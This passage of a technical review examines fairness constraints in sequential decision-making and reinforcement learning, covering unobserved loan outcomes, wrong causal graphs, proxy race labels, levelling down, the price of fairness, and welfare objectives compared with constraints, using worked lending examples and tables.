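| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 991 | 0.12 | 1,132 |
| Advantage penalties, all outcomes visible | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 920 | 0.12 | 1,069 |

In lending, the older fairness methods behaved much like plain PPO, as expected if their constraint was always satisfied. If FOCOPS used predicted outcomes, as an appendix suggests, its failure needs another explanation. SELLF met the limit without seeing what rejected applicants would have done. Excluding the starting 1,000, SELLF made a profit of 246, compared with 625 for PPO.

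In the bail simulation, no algorithm made a profit. FOCOPS ended every run with exactly its starting 1,000, which suggests that it released no one. When Valdrighi and colleagues switched the criterion to equality of opportunity, FOCOPS satisfied the limit with a disparity of zero by jailing everyone.

In school admissions, no method reached the limit, not even the one with access to every outcome, so missing outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Students' qualifications depended heavily on where they started. Similarly, in lending, every method ended with a disparity of 0.42 when the criterion was qualification parity.

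SELLF can also increase disparity. With accuracy parity as the fairness measure in lending, its disparity was 0.07, compared with 0.04 for PPO, probably because approving riskier applicants leads to more wrong decisions. Valdrighi and colleagues trained each method only once and then ran it ten times, so small differences in these results mean little.

### Objections to exploring

SELLF approves some people partly because the lender is unsure about them. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, warn that this kind of exploration may be illegal or unacceptable in areas such as criminal justice and employment. Two people with the same record can get different decisions, which could violate anti-discrimination law.

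A lender could tie exploration to the uncertainty of each prediction. Suppose it normally requires an 80% chance of repayment. It might approve someone whose estimated chance is 75%, give or take 10 points, but refuse someone at 75%, give or take 2. The rule doesn't mention groups, but it would often benefit people from groups that lenders used to exclude, because lenders have less data about them.

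Lee and colleagues simulated ten quarters of lending. When the recorded outcomes were biased, their three ways of exploring gave similar results. A method that added estimated outcomes for refused applicants to the lender's objective was fairer, with little or no loss of profit. The reason is unclear, because the published training formula counts the expected profit on refused applicants as a gain for the lender, the opposite of how the paper defines the lender's utility.

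Lenders also use *reject inference*, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in rejected applicants' outcomes by reweighting or extrapolation. This requires no risky loans, but extrapolation works only if rejected applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar records. That is doubtful if loan officers used information they didn't record.

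### A wrong causal graph

Causal limits have a different weakness. Balakrishnan and colleagues must know what causes what before they can calculate the cost. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) compared an expert's causal graph with graphs that four algorithms inferred from the records of 299 heart-failure patients. The expert's graph had 27 links, and the most successful algorithm found ten of them.

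The direct effect of gender on death was −6.9 percentage points under the expert's graph and +3.2 under one algorithm's graph. The indirect effect was −4.5 under the expert's graph and +5.0 under the algorithm's. If the direct effect were limited to 5 points in either direction, the same patient data would break the limit under the expert's graph and meet it under the algorithm's.

There were too few patients to distinguish either direct effect from zero, so the change of sign could be noise. The difference between the graphs is more informative. The algorithm kept only one of the expert's mediators, a measure of how well the heart pumps, and classified the other variables as common causes. A limit on indirect effects based on the algorithm's graph would miss most of the indirect paths in the expert's graph. The expert's graph may also be wrong, since it relies on one person's judgement and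 contains loops, which causal graphs normally exclude.

Even if the graph is correct, the estimated counterfactual pain scores can be wrong. Wang and colleagues suspect that such errors in the estimates explain the unfairness that remained under their method.

A designer can at least test how much a hidden common cause would matter. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) calculates how unfair such a cause could make a predictor, assuming that background factors have additive effects on each variable. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) uses bounds on causal effects to train predictors that stay fair despite hidden causes.

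### Missing, wrong and coarse group labels

A lender has to know each person's group to calculate the signed cost. US law generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race except for mortgages, so regulators have often inferred it from surnames and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that each inferred group is a mixture of the true groups.

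Suppose a lender approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. If 20% of the applicants labelled Black are white and 5% of those labelled white are Black, the approval rate is 54% for applicants labelled Black and 69% for those labelled white. The measured gap is therefore 15 points instead of 20.

Errors in labelling race can also make a gap look larger, because they aren't random. A method that infers race from addresses is better at identifying Black people who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If incomes are lower there, the people labelled Black will be poorer than Black applicants in general and get fewer loans. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car-insurance premiums and found that labelling errors varied with an area's racial mix and economic conditions. The estimated gap also depends on how sure the auditor must be before assigning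 a label, according to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018).

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves that proxies alone generally can't determine the true disparity, but an auditor can calculate a range of possible values. One method that Xin and colleagues describe gives a single corrected estimate, but assumes that surnames are unrelated to outcomes among people with the same race, location and other recorded features. Where the law allows it, auditors can also collect the actual race of some people in the setting under study, which *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) found improves the estimates.

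Wrong group labels can harm fairness more than missing ones. *FairSplit* (2026) tests a method for fair classification on photographs of faces. Ordinary training left a gap of 52.8 points between groups. The fair method cut this to 28.0 even with 30% of the group labels missing, but the gap was 53.1 with 30% of them wrong.

Group labels can be correct but too coarse to show where a model performs worst. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The model's accuracy ranged from 80% to 95% across groups defined by patient and image records, such as race, sex and other diagnoses, but from 61% to 92% across 15 groups that a clustering program formed from the images. A limit on the recorded groups would have missed the image groups with the lowest accuracy.

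The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the program used the model's own predictions to form the groups. The group with the lowest accuracy contained mostly images the model had marked as positive. Some groups also had no clear explanation in the records, so a designer who set a limit to protect them wouldn't know who was in them.

### When the recorded outcome is a poor proxy

Even a complete record of outcomes may measure the wrong thing. The bail study by Balakrishnan and colleagues bases its reward on whether a defendant reoffends, but courts know only about detected offences. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch 75% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 30% and 20%. A policy trained on these records will tend to detain more people from the first group, and a fairness measure based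 on the same records will treat the difference in risk as real.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods. They found proxy outcomes in 69% and selective observation in 85%. In 85%, the decision-maker's other policies could affect the outcome. For example, if a bank charges one group higher interest, people in that group become more likely to default, and their defaults then seem to justify refusing them loans.

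Small errors in the data can make a fairness measure meaningless. Fawkes and colleagues trained a classifier on census data to satisfy equalised odds. If 5% of the outcomes could be wrong and the data left out 5% of the population, they could not rule out the largest possible violation. Demographic parity was more robust because it doesn't use the outcome, but it treats every approval as a benefit, even approval for a loan that ends in default.

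Fawkes and colleagues propose *sensitivity analysis* as a remedy. The designer states how often the records might be wrong, and a program calculates the smallest and largest disparity consistent with the data. Extra assumptions narrow the range. For COMPAS, the designer might assume that nobody is falsely recorded as reoffending, so that all the errors are undetected offences. A wrong assumption gives false confidence, so they recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible.

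### When the population changes

A policy can also meet its limit at first and exceed it later. Suppose a lender uses score cut-offs and approves 60% of group A and 56% of group B. If a recession lowers scores in group B so that only 45% reach the cut-off, the gap in approval rates rises from 4 percentage points to 15 without any change in the policy. The lender's forecast of long-run costs also fails if borrowers no longer respond to loans as they did in training.

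Valdrighi and colleagues assume that these responses stay the same and suggest retraining periodically if they don't, but they did not test such a change. Even with fixed responses, SELLF's disparity rose from 0.05 to 0.08 during one lending simulation. Retraining is slow because the lender has to wait for new borrowers to repay or default.

People may also stop applying. Fawkes and colleagues describe a firm whose history of discrimination deters women from applying. If the firm now hires the same share of its male and female applicants, it satisfies demographic parity, although it hires few women. Measuring fairness against everyone who might have applied would reveal the problem, but the firm has no records of people who didn't apply.

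## How much welfare does a fairness limit cost, and who pays?

Even a limit that measures the right thing lowers the decision-maker's reward, because it rules out some policies that would earn more. The *price of fairness* is the share of the best attainable reward that the decision-maker loses by respecting the limit. If a lender could earn 100 without the limit but earns 90 under it, the price of fairness is 10%. This figure doesn't include any gains or losses to the applicants.

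### Levelling up and levelling down

Suppose two groups of applicants are equally large, and 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay a loan. The lender can tell who would repay. A repaid loan earns 1 and an unpaid one loses 0.5. Without a fairness limit, the lender approves exactly the applicants who would repay. It earns 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 per applicant, and the gap in approval rates is 0.3.

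Now suppose the gap may be at most 0.1. The lender can approve more people in B or fewer in A. Narrowing the gap by one percentage point through B means making bad loans to 1% of B, or 0.5% of all applicants, which costs 0.0025 per applicant. Doing it through A means refusing good loans to 1% of A, which costs 0.005 per applicant. The lender therefore raises B's approval rate to 50%, and its profit falls to 0.40.

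If a bad loan loses 2 instead of 0.5, approving another 1% of group B costs 0.01, twice as much as refusing 1% of group A. So the lender now meets the same limit by turning away creditworthy applicants in group A.

| Loss on a bad loan | Limit on the gap | Approved in A | Approved in B | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 2 | None | 60% | 30% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.40 |
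| 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 40% | 30% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.30 |

The Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which welfare falls as the limit tightens. It is 0.25 when a bad loan loses 0.5, so tightening the limit from 0.1 to zero lowers welfare by 0.025. When a bad loan loses 2, the multiplier is 0.5 and the same tightening lowers welfare by 0.05.

*Levelling down* means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off. With a loss of 2 and a limit of 0.1, the lender refuses one in three of A's creditworthy applicants. These refusals don't get anyone in B a loan, so they hurt A and the lender and benefit no one.

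The lender switches from one response to the other when the loss on a bad loan passes 1. At a loss of 0.99, it approves 55% of all applicants and earns 0.351 per applicant. At 1.01, it approves 35% and earns 0.350. The lender's earnings would barely change, but a fifth of all applicants would lose their loans. A designer who looks only at the multiplier and the gap would miss this too.

Levelling up isn't always good for B either. In this example, every extra borrower in B defaults. If a default damages credit scores as much as it does in Liu and colleagues' model, the limit may harm these borrowers too.

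The choice of fairness measure can also determine who bears the loss. *Effect of Resources on the Efficiency-Fairness Tradeoff for Allocation Problems* (Singh, Kanich and Kash, 2026) points out that absolute and relative measures of fairness lead to different desirable solutions. Suppose the designer replaces the gap limit of 0.1 with a rule that B's approval rate must be at least five-sixths of A's. Rates of 60% and 50% satisfy both rules, but 40% and 30% satisfy only the gap limit. To level down under the ratio rule, the lender would have to cut A's rate to 36% instead of 40%. This costs more, so the lender levels down only if a bad loan loses more than 1.2. At a loss of 1.1, it would level down under the gap limit and level up under the ratio rule.

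Equality of opportunity would cost nothing in any of these cases, because the unconstrained lender already approves everyone who would repay.

### Why stricter limits cost more

Suppose a lender tosses a coin for each applicant, using the unconstrained policy on heads and the full-parity policy on tails. When a bad loan loses 0.5, this gives a gap of 0.15 and a profit of 0.4125, both halfway between the two policies' results. The best policy under a limit of 0.15 must therefore earn at least 0.4125.

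The same argument works for any two thresholds, so a curve of the best return against the threshold never falls below a straight line between two of its points. Each tightening therefore lowers the best return by at least as much as the previous one of the same size. In the lending example, the reductions are equal because all bad loans lose the same amount. In a more realistic population, the lender would first change its decisions on the applicants closest to its break-even point, where each change costs little. The loss of 1/L² under the similarity condition arises for the same reason.

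This argument requires costs that don't change with the policy. If they do change, a mixture of two policies can have a higher cost than either one, and the curve can have any upward-sloping shape.

### A loan simulation in which fairness is cheap

Wen and colleagues measured how much a gap limit of 0.1 reduced the lender's reward in their simulated loan market. They based the starting populations on credit-score data, with white applicants as the majority group and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants together as the minority group. The table gives the lender's reward and the gap between the groups for two fairness criteria.

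| Policy | Parity: reward | Parity: gap | Equal opportunity: reward | Equal opportunity: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind, no limit | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Limit, ignoring dynamics | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Limit, with dynamics | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

The race-blind policy is the most profitable because the tallies of good and bad signs contain everything the lender needs to know about an applicant. It also has the largest gap. Reducing the gap under parity from 0.42 to 0.10 lowered the reward by only 0.03, or 0.3%. For equality of opportunity, the loss was too small to show.

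The conservative policy gives every applicant the same chance of a loan, so it satisfies every parity limit. It loses about 4%, so the best policy that meets a parity limit can't lose more than that in this simulation. The result shows that a lender who accounts for dynamics can meet the limit with little loss here, but no parity limit could have caused a large loss in this setting.

The size of the reward is also hard to interpret. In the published parameters, applicants repay about 68% of the time on average and the interest rate is 17%, so a loan of 1 to the average applicant would lose about 0.20 under the printed profit formula. A lender who had to treat everyone alike would do best to lend to nobody and earn nothing, rather than 10.00. Yet Wen and colleagues write that they chose an interest rate at which the average applicant is profitable, so a parameter or the formula may be misprinted.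 They set several other parameters by intuition because they aimed to show what happens when a lender ignores dynamics.

Losses were much larger in other simulations. In the lending test of SELLF, the method that deals with unseen repayments, the lender earned about three-fifths less profit than with plain PPO.

### When the fair policy helps nobody

In a one-step health-subsidy simulation, Balakrishnan and colleagues traced how the government's return changed with the threshold for several of the principles in SCALES. Under most of them, a strict enough limit produced a policy that refused everyone a subsidy, an extreme form of levelling down.

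Refusing everyone a subsidy and giving everyone one both satisfy any limit on how gender affects decisions, but subsidies cost the government money. An optimiser that must treat everyone alike will select whichever uniform policy has the higher reward.

Group outcome fairness was different because it limits the effect of gender on people's results. Among the employed people in the earlier example, refusing everyone a subsidy leaves a gap of 0.8 between women's and men's average benefits, while subsidising only men narrows it to 0.5. Refusing everyone therefore doesn't meet a strict limit on results, and the government has to subsidise one group to get closer to it. In the simulation, group outcome fairness reduced the return by roughly 20%.

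The paper's main text lists both group outcome fairness and individual procedural fairness as exceptions that avoided refusing everyone, but a figure caption mentions only group outcome fairness.

There is a more serious problem with the reward. In the printed equations, the difference in reward between giving a person a subsidy and refusing one is

$$-3(1-E) - 7(1-H) - 5(1-G)$$

where $E$, $H$ and $G$ represent employment, health and gender, each coded as 0 or 1. The difference is zero if all three are 1 and negative for everyone else. Refusing everyone would then be an optimal policy even without a fairness limit, and any principle that this policy satisfies would have a price of zero. But the reported unconstrained policy does give subsidies, and its return falls as the limits tighten. The simulation must have used a different reward from the printed one. Balakrishnan and colleagues promised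 to release their code, which could settle the matter. Until then, the 20% figure is weak evidence about the size of the price, though the reason why uniform refusal satisfies so many principles doesn't depend on the reward.

In their third case study, which applies the framework to bail decisions using the COMPAS data, they found that removing the sensitive attribute may not give the best fair policy. A race-blind policy can still exceed a limit on the total effect of race, through features such as prior offences. If the limit covers only the direct effect, a race-blind policy meets it but uses none of the tolerance, so the best policy within the limit earns at least as much and may earn more.

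### Who is held back, and what could be done instead

Levelling down also happens outside invented examples. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups and can even leave all groups worse off. THIS Institute, a centre for research on healthcare improvement at the University of Cambridge, similarly says that existing fairness methods for tools that predict patients' health often only lower the algorithm's performance for advantaged groups. It recommends reporting the net benefit to each group, which would show when a gap had closed because the advantaged group was doing worse.

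*Learning to be fair* describes a programme that gives people rides to court so that they don't miss hearings. If one group lives further away, its rides cost more, and requiring equal spending per person across groups would typically mean fewer rides overall. Suppose a ride costs $5 for one group and $20 for another of the same size, and the budget is $1,000. Spending everything on the nearer group pays for 200 rides. Equal spending pays for 100 rides for the nearer group and 25 for the other, so the nearer group loses 100 rides and the more distant group gains 25. Some people might accept that trade-off, but a designer should know how large it is before choosing the rule.

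Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their method can hold back better-off groups. They illustrate this with a grid of four rooms in which circles and diamonds start about equally far from a goal. Circles move exactly as intended, while diamonds often move at random. Under the fairness limit, the circles take slightly longer routes so that both groups need about the same time. The extra steps don't get the diamonds to the goal any sooner. The method also slowed down the smaller agents in the maze experiment. Satija and colleagues warn against using their algorithms where this kind of fairness is unsuitable.

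They say the worse-off group would ideally do better instead. Their method can't ensure this because it only restricts which policies the decision-maker may choose, and no policy can widen the maze's shortcut so that the large agents fit through.

Satija and colleagues therefore propose letting the designer change part of the environment at some cost, and searching for the best combination of environment and policy. The existing framework of *configurable MDPs* provides tools for this, but without fairness constraints. The problem is harder than the original because each change to the environment can make past data obsolete. They suggest it would be more manageable if the system were allowed to break the fairness limit while learning. They leave all this to future work.

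The two-group lending example shows what such a change could be worth. Suppose a bad loan loses 2, the gap limit is 0.1, and the lender could pay for financial advice that raises the share of B who would repay from 30% to 50%. The lender could then approve every creditworthy applicant in both groups and earn 0.55 per applicant before paying for the advice, compared with 0.35 from levelling down. The advice is therefore worth 2 for each person who becomes creditworthy, because the lender earns 1 from that person's loan and 1 from the additional person it can then approve in A. Without the fairness limit, the advice would be worth only 1 for each such person. A constraint can thus give the decision-maker a reason to help the worse-off group, but only if it has an action that helps them.

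### How high can the price get in one round?

Jabbari and Wang define the price of fairness as the largest share of profit that a fairness limit could cost in any population. They prove that, for their limit on the gap in average scores, this price can get arbitrarily close to 100% as the permitted gap shrinks.

In an example based on their proof, everyone in group A always repays, while people in group B repay 52.4% of the time. A repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 1.1, so loans to group B just break even. A repaid loan also raises the borrower's score by 10 points, and a default lowers it by 10. Group A starts 0.1 points ahead, and the gap after the round may be at most 1 point.

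Lending to everyone in A would raise that group's average by 10 points, while lending to everyone in B would raise B's by only 0.48 points, since nearly half of those loans end in default. To stay within the limit, the lender can approve only about 14% of A, so it loses 86% of its profit. With a limit of zero, it would lose 96%. The lender levels down by refusing people in A who were certain to repay, because their success would widen the gap.

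The example is artificial. The groups' average scores differ by only 0.1 points, but no score occurs in both groups, and their chances of repaying are 100% and 52%.

Jabbari and Wang therefore prove a second result for groups that are nearly identical. Suppose 99% of each group has the same very low score and almost no chance of repaying, while the remaining 1% is as in the previous example. Assume also that the lender never makes a loan that is expected both to lose money and to lower the borrower's score. The lender can again lose almost all its profit.

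But little profit is at stake in this case, about 0.005 per applicant. Lending to everyone creditworthy in A raises the group's average by only 0.1 points, so a limit of 1 point has no effect. The price approaches 100% only if the limit is far below 0.1 points. Similar groups don't guarantee a low price, as the theorem shows, but a designer would have little reason to set such a strict limit.

The price is lower under certain conditions, but the guarantee is weak. Even in the best case, it ensures only that the lender keeps one-eighth of its profit. The proof uses a policy that makes no loans to A.

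### Can the price vanish over time?

Jabbari and Wang reach a much more optimistic conclusion about lending over many rounds. They study *investment policies*, under which the lender makes loans to people whose scores are likely to improve, even if the first loans lose money. Because scores have a maximum, the gap between the two groups closes as borrowers in both approach it, and the lender earns the highest possible profit on each borrower.

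The lender pays for this investment only once. Suppose no policy can earn more than 1 per round, and the lender loses 1 per round for ten rounds, then earns 1 per round after that. Over 100 rounds, it earns 90 − 10 = 80, so the price is at most 20% of the best possible profit. Over 1,000 rounds, it is at most 2%. Jabbari and Wang describe the early loss as a down payment and conclude that short horizons partly cause the conflict between fairness and profit.

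The loss from a fairness limit approaches zero partly because a patient lender would do much the same without one. The proof assumes that the most profitable long-run policy also brings everyone it can to the maximum score.

The result also depends on not discounting profits. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 in the example, the first ten rounds account for almost a tenth of the total weight, and the price stays at about 19% however long the lending continues. With γ = 0.9, those rounds account for 65%, and the lender loses money overall. Most other work on constrained MDPs uses discounted returns, under which the early loss never becomes negligible.

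### Testing the assumptions

Jabbari and Wang analyse two versions of the long-run model. In one, a borrower's score changes after every loan, and the theorem requires everyone who might get a loan to be very unlikely to default. Each person's chance of default can be at most β divided by the product of the maximum score and a large constant, where β is a number of points smaller than the part of A's lead that comes from these potential borrowers. For example, if β is 10, the maximum score is 100 and the constant is 10, the chance of default can be at most 1%.

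This requirement excludes most of the people for whom investment matters. A borrower with a 99% chance of repaying is unprofitable only if a default costs more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. In Liu and colleagues' example, the investment candidates had repayment chances between 67% and 80%, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also requires the chance of default to fall by at least two-thirds each time a borrower repays.

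In the other version, the lender makes several loans to each person before updating the score, so good and bad luck average out. The number of loans must be at least 5 × (points gained from success + points lost from failure) × the logarithm of the number of rounds. If a repaid loan adds 2 points, a default takes away 10 and there are 100 rounds, the lender must make 277 loans to each person before each update. The theorem also assumes that a loan raises every borrower's expected score, however low their score is to begin with.

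In the first version, some people are too risky for any loan. A loan would on average lose money and lower their scores, so no permitted policy ever selects them, and their scores never change. The fairness limit can avoid reducing welfare only if the gap it permits is large enough to account for these people. For each group, Jabbari and Wang multiply the never-selected people's average score by their share of the group. The permitted gap must be at least β plus the larger of the two results.

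That limit can be very loose. Suppose 40% of A and 50% of B have a score of 40 and never get a loan, while everyone else has a score of 90. The average is 70 in A and 65 in B, a gap of 5 points. The never-selected people contribute 16 points to A's average and 20 to B's, and β can be 8. The permitted gap must then be at least 28 points, more than five times the actual gap. The lender already meets this limit without changing anything, so it's not surprising that the limit doesn't reduce welfare.

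The same example shows a flaw in the theorem. Under its assumptions, the gap should shrink by more than half of β, which is 4 points. But if everyone who gets loans rises from 90 to 100, the averages become 76 and 70, and the gap grows from 5 points to 6. The proof doesn't account for more people being able to rise in A than in B. It holds if the two groups have equal shares of people who never get a loan. If the disadvantaged group has a larger share, investing in everyone else can widen the gap, and those who never get a loan lose out.

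The theorems also apply the fairness limit only at the end, so a policy may exceed it in every earlier round. Jabbari and Wang leave the case of a limit at every step to future work.

### A million simulated borrowers

Jabbari and Wang also ran a simulation with a million people over 100 rounds, in which the chance of success rose in a straight line with the score. Group A made up 70% of the population and had an average score of 90 out of 100, compared with 70 for group B. They compared four policies:

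- A **myopic** policy maximised profit in the current round.
- An **investment** policy maximised the expected growth in scores.
- A **threshold** policy maximised current profit while allowing only a small gap between the groups' expected average scores.
- A **zero-gap** policy used a linear program to make the expected averages equal in every round.

On average over five runs, the investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than the other three policies, even though the simulation broke the theorem's assumption about how quickly the chance of default falls. This suggests that investment can work under weaker conditions than the theorem requires.

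However, the published settings are hard to reconcile with this result. In the appendix, a success adds 2 points to a score and a failure subtracts 14, so a loan would raise a person's expected score only if their chance of success was above 87.5%. Given the stated spread of scores, fewer than one in a thousand people in B would qualify at the start. The investment policy would lend mostly to A and widen the gap.

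The figure of 14 is probably a misprint, since it also breaks the assumption that loans profitable for the lender don't lower borrowers' expected scores. But correcting it creates another puzzle, because the investment and myopic policies should then perform almost equally well. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 2 points or less, as that assumption requires, both policies would lend to nearly everyone. The myopic policy would do so because a loan is profitable at any score above 50, and almost everyone starts above that.

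The comparison also doesn't measure how much the fairness limit reduces long-run profit. The three policies compared with the investment policy all choose what is best for the current round, so the investment policy's higher profit shows the value of planning ahead. To measure the limit's effect, the simulation would have to compare the best long-run policy that meets the limit with the best long-run policy that ignores it.

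## Should fairness be a constraint or part of the objective, and how is the threshold chosen?

Under a limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates, a lender who approves 60% of both groups and one who approves 10% of both count as equally fair. Other fairness principles also depend on how much each person gets, and a designer can put these in the objective instead.

### Rules for sharing benefits

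*Maximin*, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, looks only at the worst-off person, while *equity theory* requires rewards in proportion to contributions. Balakrishnan and colleagues put maximin in the objective, where the reward at each step is the smallest individual's reward plus the shared reward. They put equity theory in a constraint, which applies to every pair of people:

$$\left|\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_i]}{b_i} - \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_j]}{b_j}\right| \le d$$

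Here $b_i$ is person $i$'s contribution. If Ana works three hours and Ben works one, paying them 6 and 2 meets the limit, because each gets 2 per hour. Paying both nothing also meets it. The ratio is undefined for anyone who contributes nothing.

Even maximin does not guarantee that the worst-off person gains, because the objective also includes the shared reward. If subsidising everyone raises the smallest benefit by 1 but costs the government 5, the best policy is to refuse everyone.

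A *social welfare function* can take a position between maximising the total and looking only at the worst-off. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, want a function that prefers any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, treats everyone alike, and counts a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one as an improvement, as long as the transfer is smaller than the gap between them. Their choice is the *generalised Gini* function, which sorts people's returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight:

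$$W(J) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i J_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0$$

With two people and weights of 2/3 on the lower return and 1/3 on the higher, returns of 10 and 2 score 4.67, while returns of 6 and 6 score 6. Returns of 8 and 5 also score 6, because the extra unit in total offsets the gap of 3. With nearly equal weights, the function is close to a plain average, and with almost all the weight on the lowest return, it is close to maximin.

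*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues for *Nash welfare*, the product of everyone's returns. The same three distributions then score 20, 36 and 40, so 8 and 5 ranks above 6 and 6. Measuring one person's reward in different units doesn't change the ranking, which is an advantage of using the product.

### The minimum of what?

Suppose a government has one benefit to give at each of two steps, and two people who could receive it. If it alternates between them, the rewards are (1,0) and then (0,1). Each person ends up with 1, but the minimum at each step is 0. If the government instead tosses a single coin and gives both benefits to the winner, each person's expected total is still 1, but one of them ends up with nothing.

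| What maximin applies to | Taking turns | One coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Each step, then added up | 0 | 0 |
| The totals in each run, then averaged over runs | 1 | 0 |
| The expected totals | 1 | 1 |

SCALES uses the version in the top row, which can produce poor results. Suppose the government could also split each benefit, but so wastefully that each person gets only 0.2 per step. The per-step minimums then add up to 0.4, so splitting scores higher than taking turns, even though each person ends up with 0.4 instead of 1.

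Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, favor the version in the bottom row, arguing that averaging the welfare of each run can't ensure fairness. That claim seems too strong, because the coin toss gets the best possible score in the bottom row, and whether it is fair depends on whether an equal chance is enough or people should also end up with similar amounts.

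### Why the best action depends on the past

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the *Bellman principle*: the best plan from any state onwards does not depend on what happened earlier. This holds when the objective is a sum of rewards, because past rewards add the same amount to every option, but it fails when the objective is a welfare function of each person's total reward.

Suppose Ana has already received 4 and Ben nothing. The government can now give Ben 4, or give each of them 2. If it applies maximin only to what they will receive from now on, it prefers the even split, because the minimum is 2 instead of 0. If it applies maximin to their totals, it prefers giving Ben 4, because both then end up with 4 instead of 6 and 2. A government that made its plan at the start would therefore want to abandon it halfway if it then considered only what was still to be received.

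Siddique and colleagues give a similar example for the generalised Gini function and conclude that dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state by working backwards, does not directly apply. The conflict disappears if the goal is the long-run average reward and the decision-maker can eventually get from any lasting state to any other, because the best achievable average is then the same from every starting point.

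Learning is also harder because whether an action is a mistake depends on the rest of the policy, as Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) find in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*. The usual guarantees, which count mistakes or add up lost reward, therefore do not readily carry over. Cousins and colleagues developed a learning algorithm for this setting, but Eaton and colleagues point out that the results hold mainly for models small enough to list every state.

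The two papers led by Siddique disagree about whether a policy needs memory. The 2020 paper proves that a policy can maximise the welfare of expected totals using only the present state, if it can randomise. According to the 2026 paper, the best policy generally depends on the rewards so far. The 2020 result is right for the welfare of expected totals, because those totals depend only on the occupancy measure, and a policy without memory can reproduce the occupancy measure of any other policy. In a run of fixed length, the policy without memory also needs to know the step number.

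Memory helps when welfare applies to each actual run. For example, two children can take turns only if the state records who got the last doughnut.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example in which the expected Nash welfare of policies without memory shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows. The paper's learning method records what each person has received, adds an estimate of what each will receive, and picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare.

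### The case for each side

The main argument for limits is that outsiders can check them. A regulator can compare a lender's approval rates with a published limit without knowing the lender's profits. To check that a lender maximises a welfare function, the regulator would have to know which other policies were available and how much welfare each would have produced.

With a limit, the designer also doesn't have to decide in advance how much profit a smaller gap is worth. Defenders of welfare functions can reply that the limit still implies an exchange rate, which can be read from the Lagrange multiplier afterwards. If nobody checks the multiplier, the designer may have accepted a rate that no one would have agreed to.

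The strongest argument for welfare functions is that they never reward levelling down, since making one person worse off while helping nobody can't raise the score. This protection covers only the people whose returns the function includes, and it is weaker when the objective also includes the decision-maker's costs, as in the subsidy example.

A welfare objective always has a solution when the states and actions are finite, but sometimes no policy can meet a fairness limit. That failure is useful because the designer learns that the available actions can't achieve the required standard. A program that maximises welfare instead returns its best policy, however unequal the result.

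Another weakness of welfare functions that treat everyone alike is that they ignore groups. Suppose four people, two from each of two groups, receive returns of 10, 10, 2 and 2. The score is the same whether both low returns go to one group or each group gets one. The designer can apply the function to group averages instead, but that hides inequality within each group.

The choice is less stark than it seems, because a designer can write maximin as a set of limits:

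$$\max_{\pi,\,v}\ v \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \ge v \ \text{ for every person } i$$

This is a minimum guarantee that the optimiser raises as far as it can. The generalised Gini function has a similar form. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, $v$ must not exceed either $\frac{2}{3}J_1 + \frac{1}{3}J_2$ or $\frac{1}{3}J_1 + \frac{2}{3}J_2$. Both expressions are linear in the occupancy measure, so a linear program can find the best policy in a small, known model.

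### A loan simulation that compares them

*Fairness Over Utilities Via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2022) compares a limit with a weighted objective. Each lender has limited cash and makes ten decisions about applicants, who each have one of three credit scores. Members of the disadvantaged group are less likely to improve their score by repaying a loan. One lender maximises profit while keeping the gap between the groups' approval rates for qualified applicants below 5 percentage points. Two others add credit scores to the objective, and one of these also adds equality of scores. The table gives averages over 5,000 runs.

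| Lender | Profit | Score, disadvantaged group | Score, advantaged group | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Profit, with the limit | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Profit and scores | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Profit, scores and equality | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.07 |

The limit reduced profit, lowered both groups' scores and almost doubled the gap between them. The weighted objectives raised both groups' scores, but adding scores to the objective cost the lender a third of its profit, and adding equality cost more than half of what was left.

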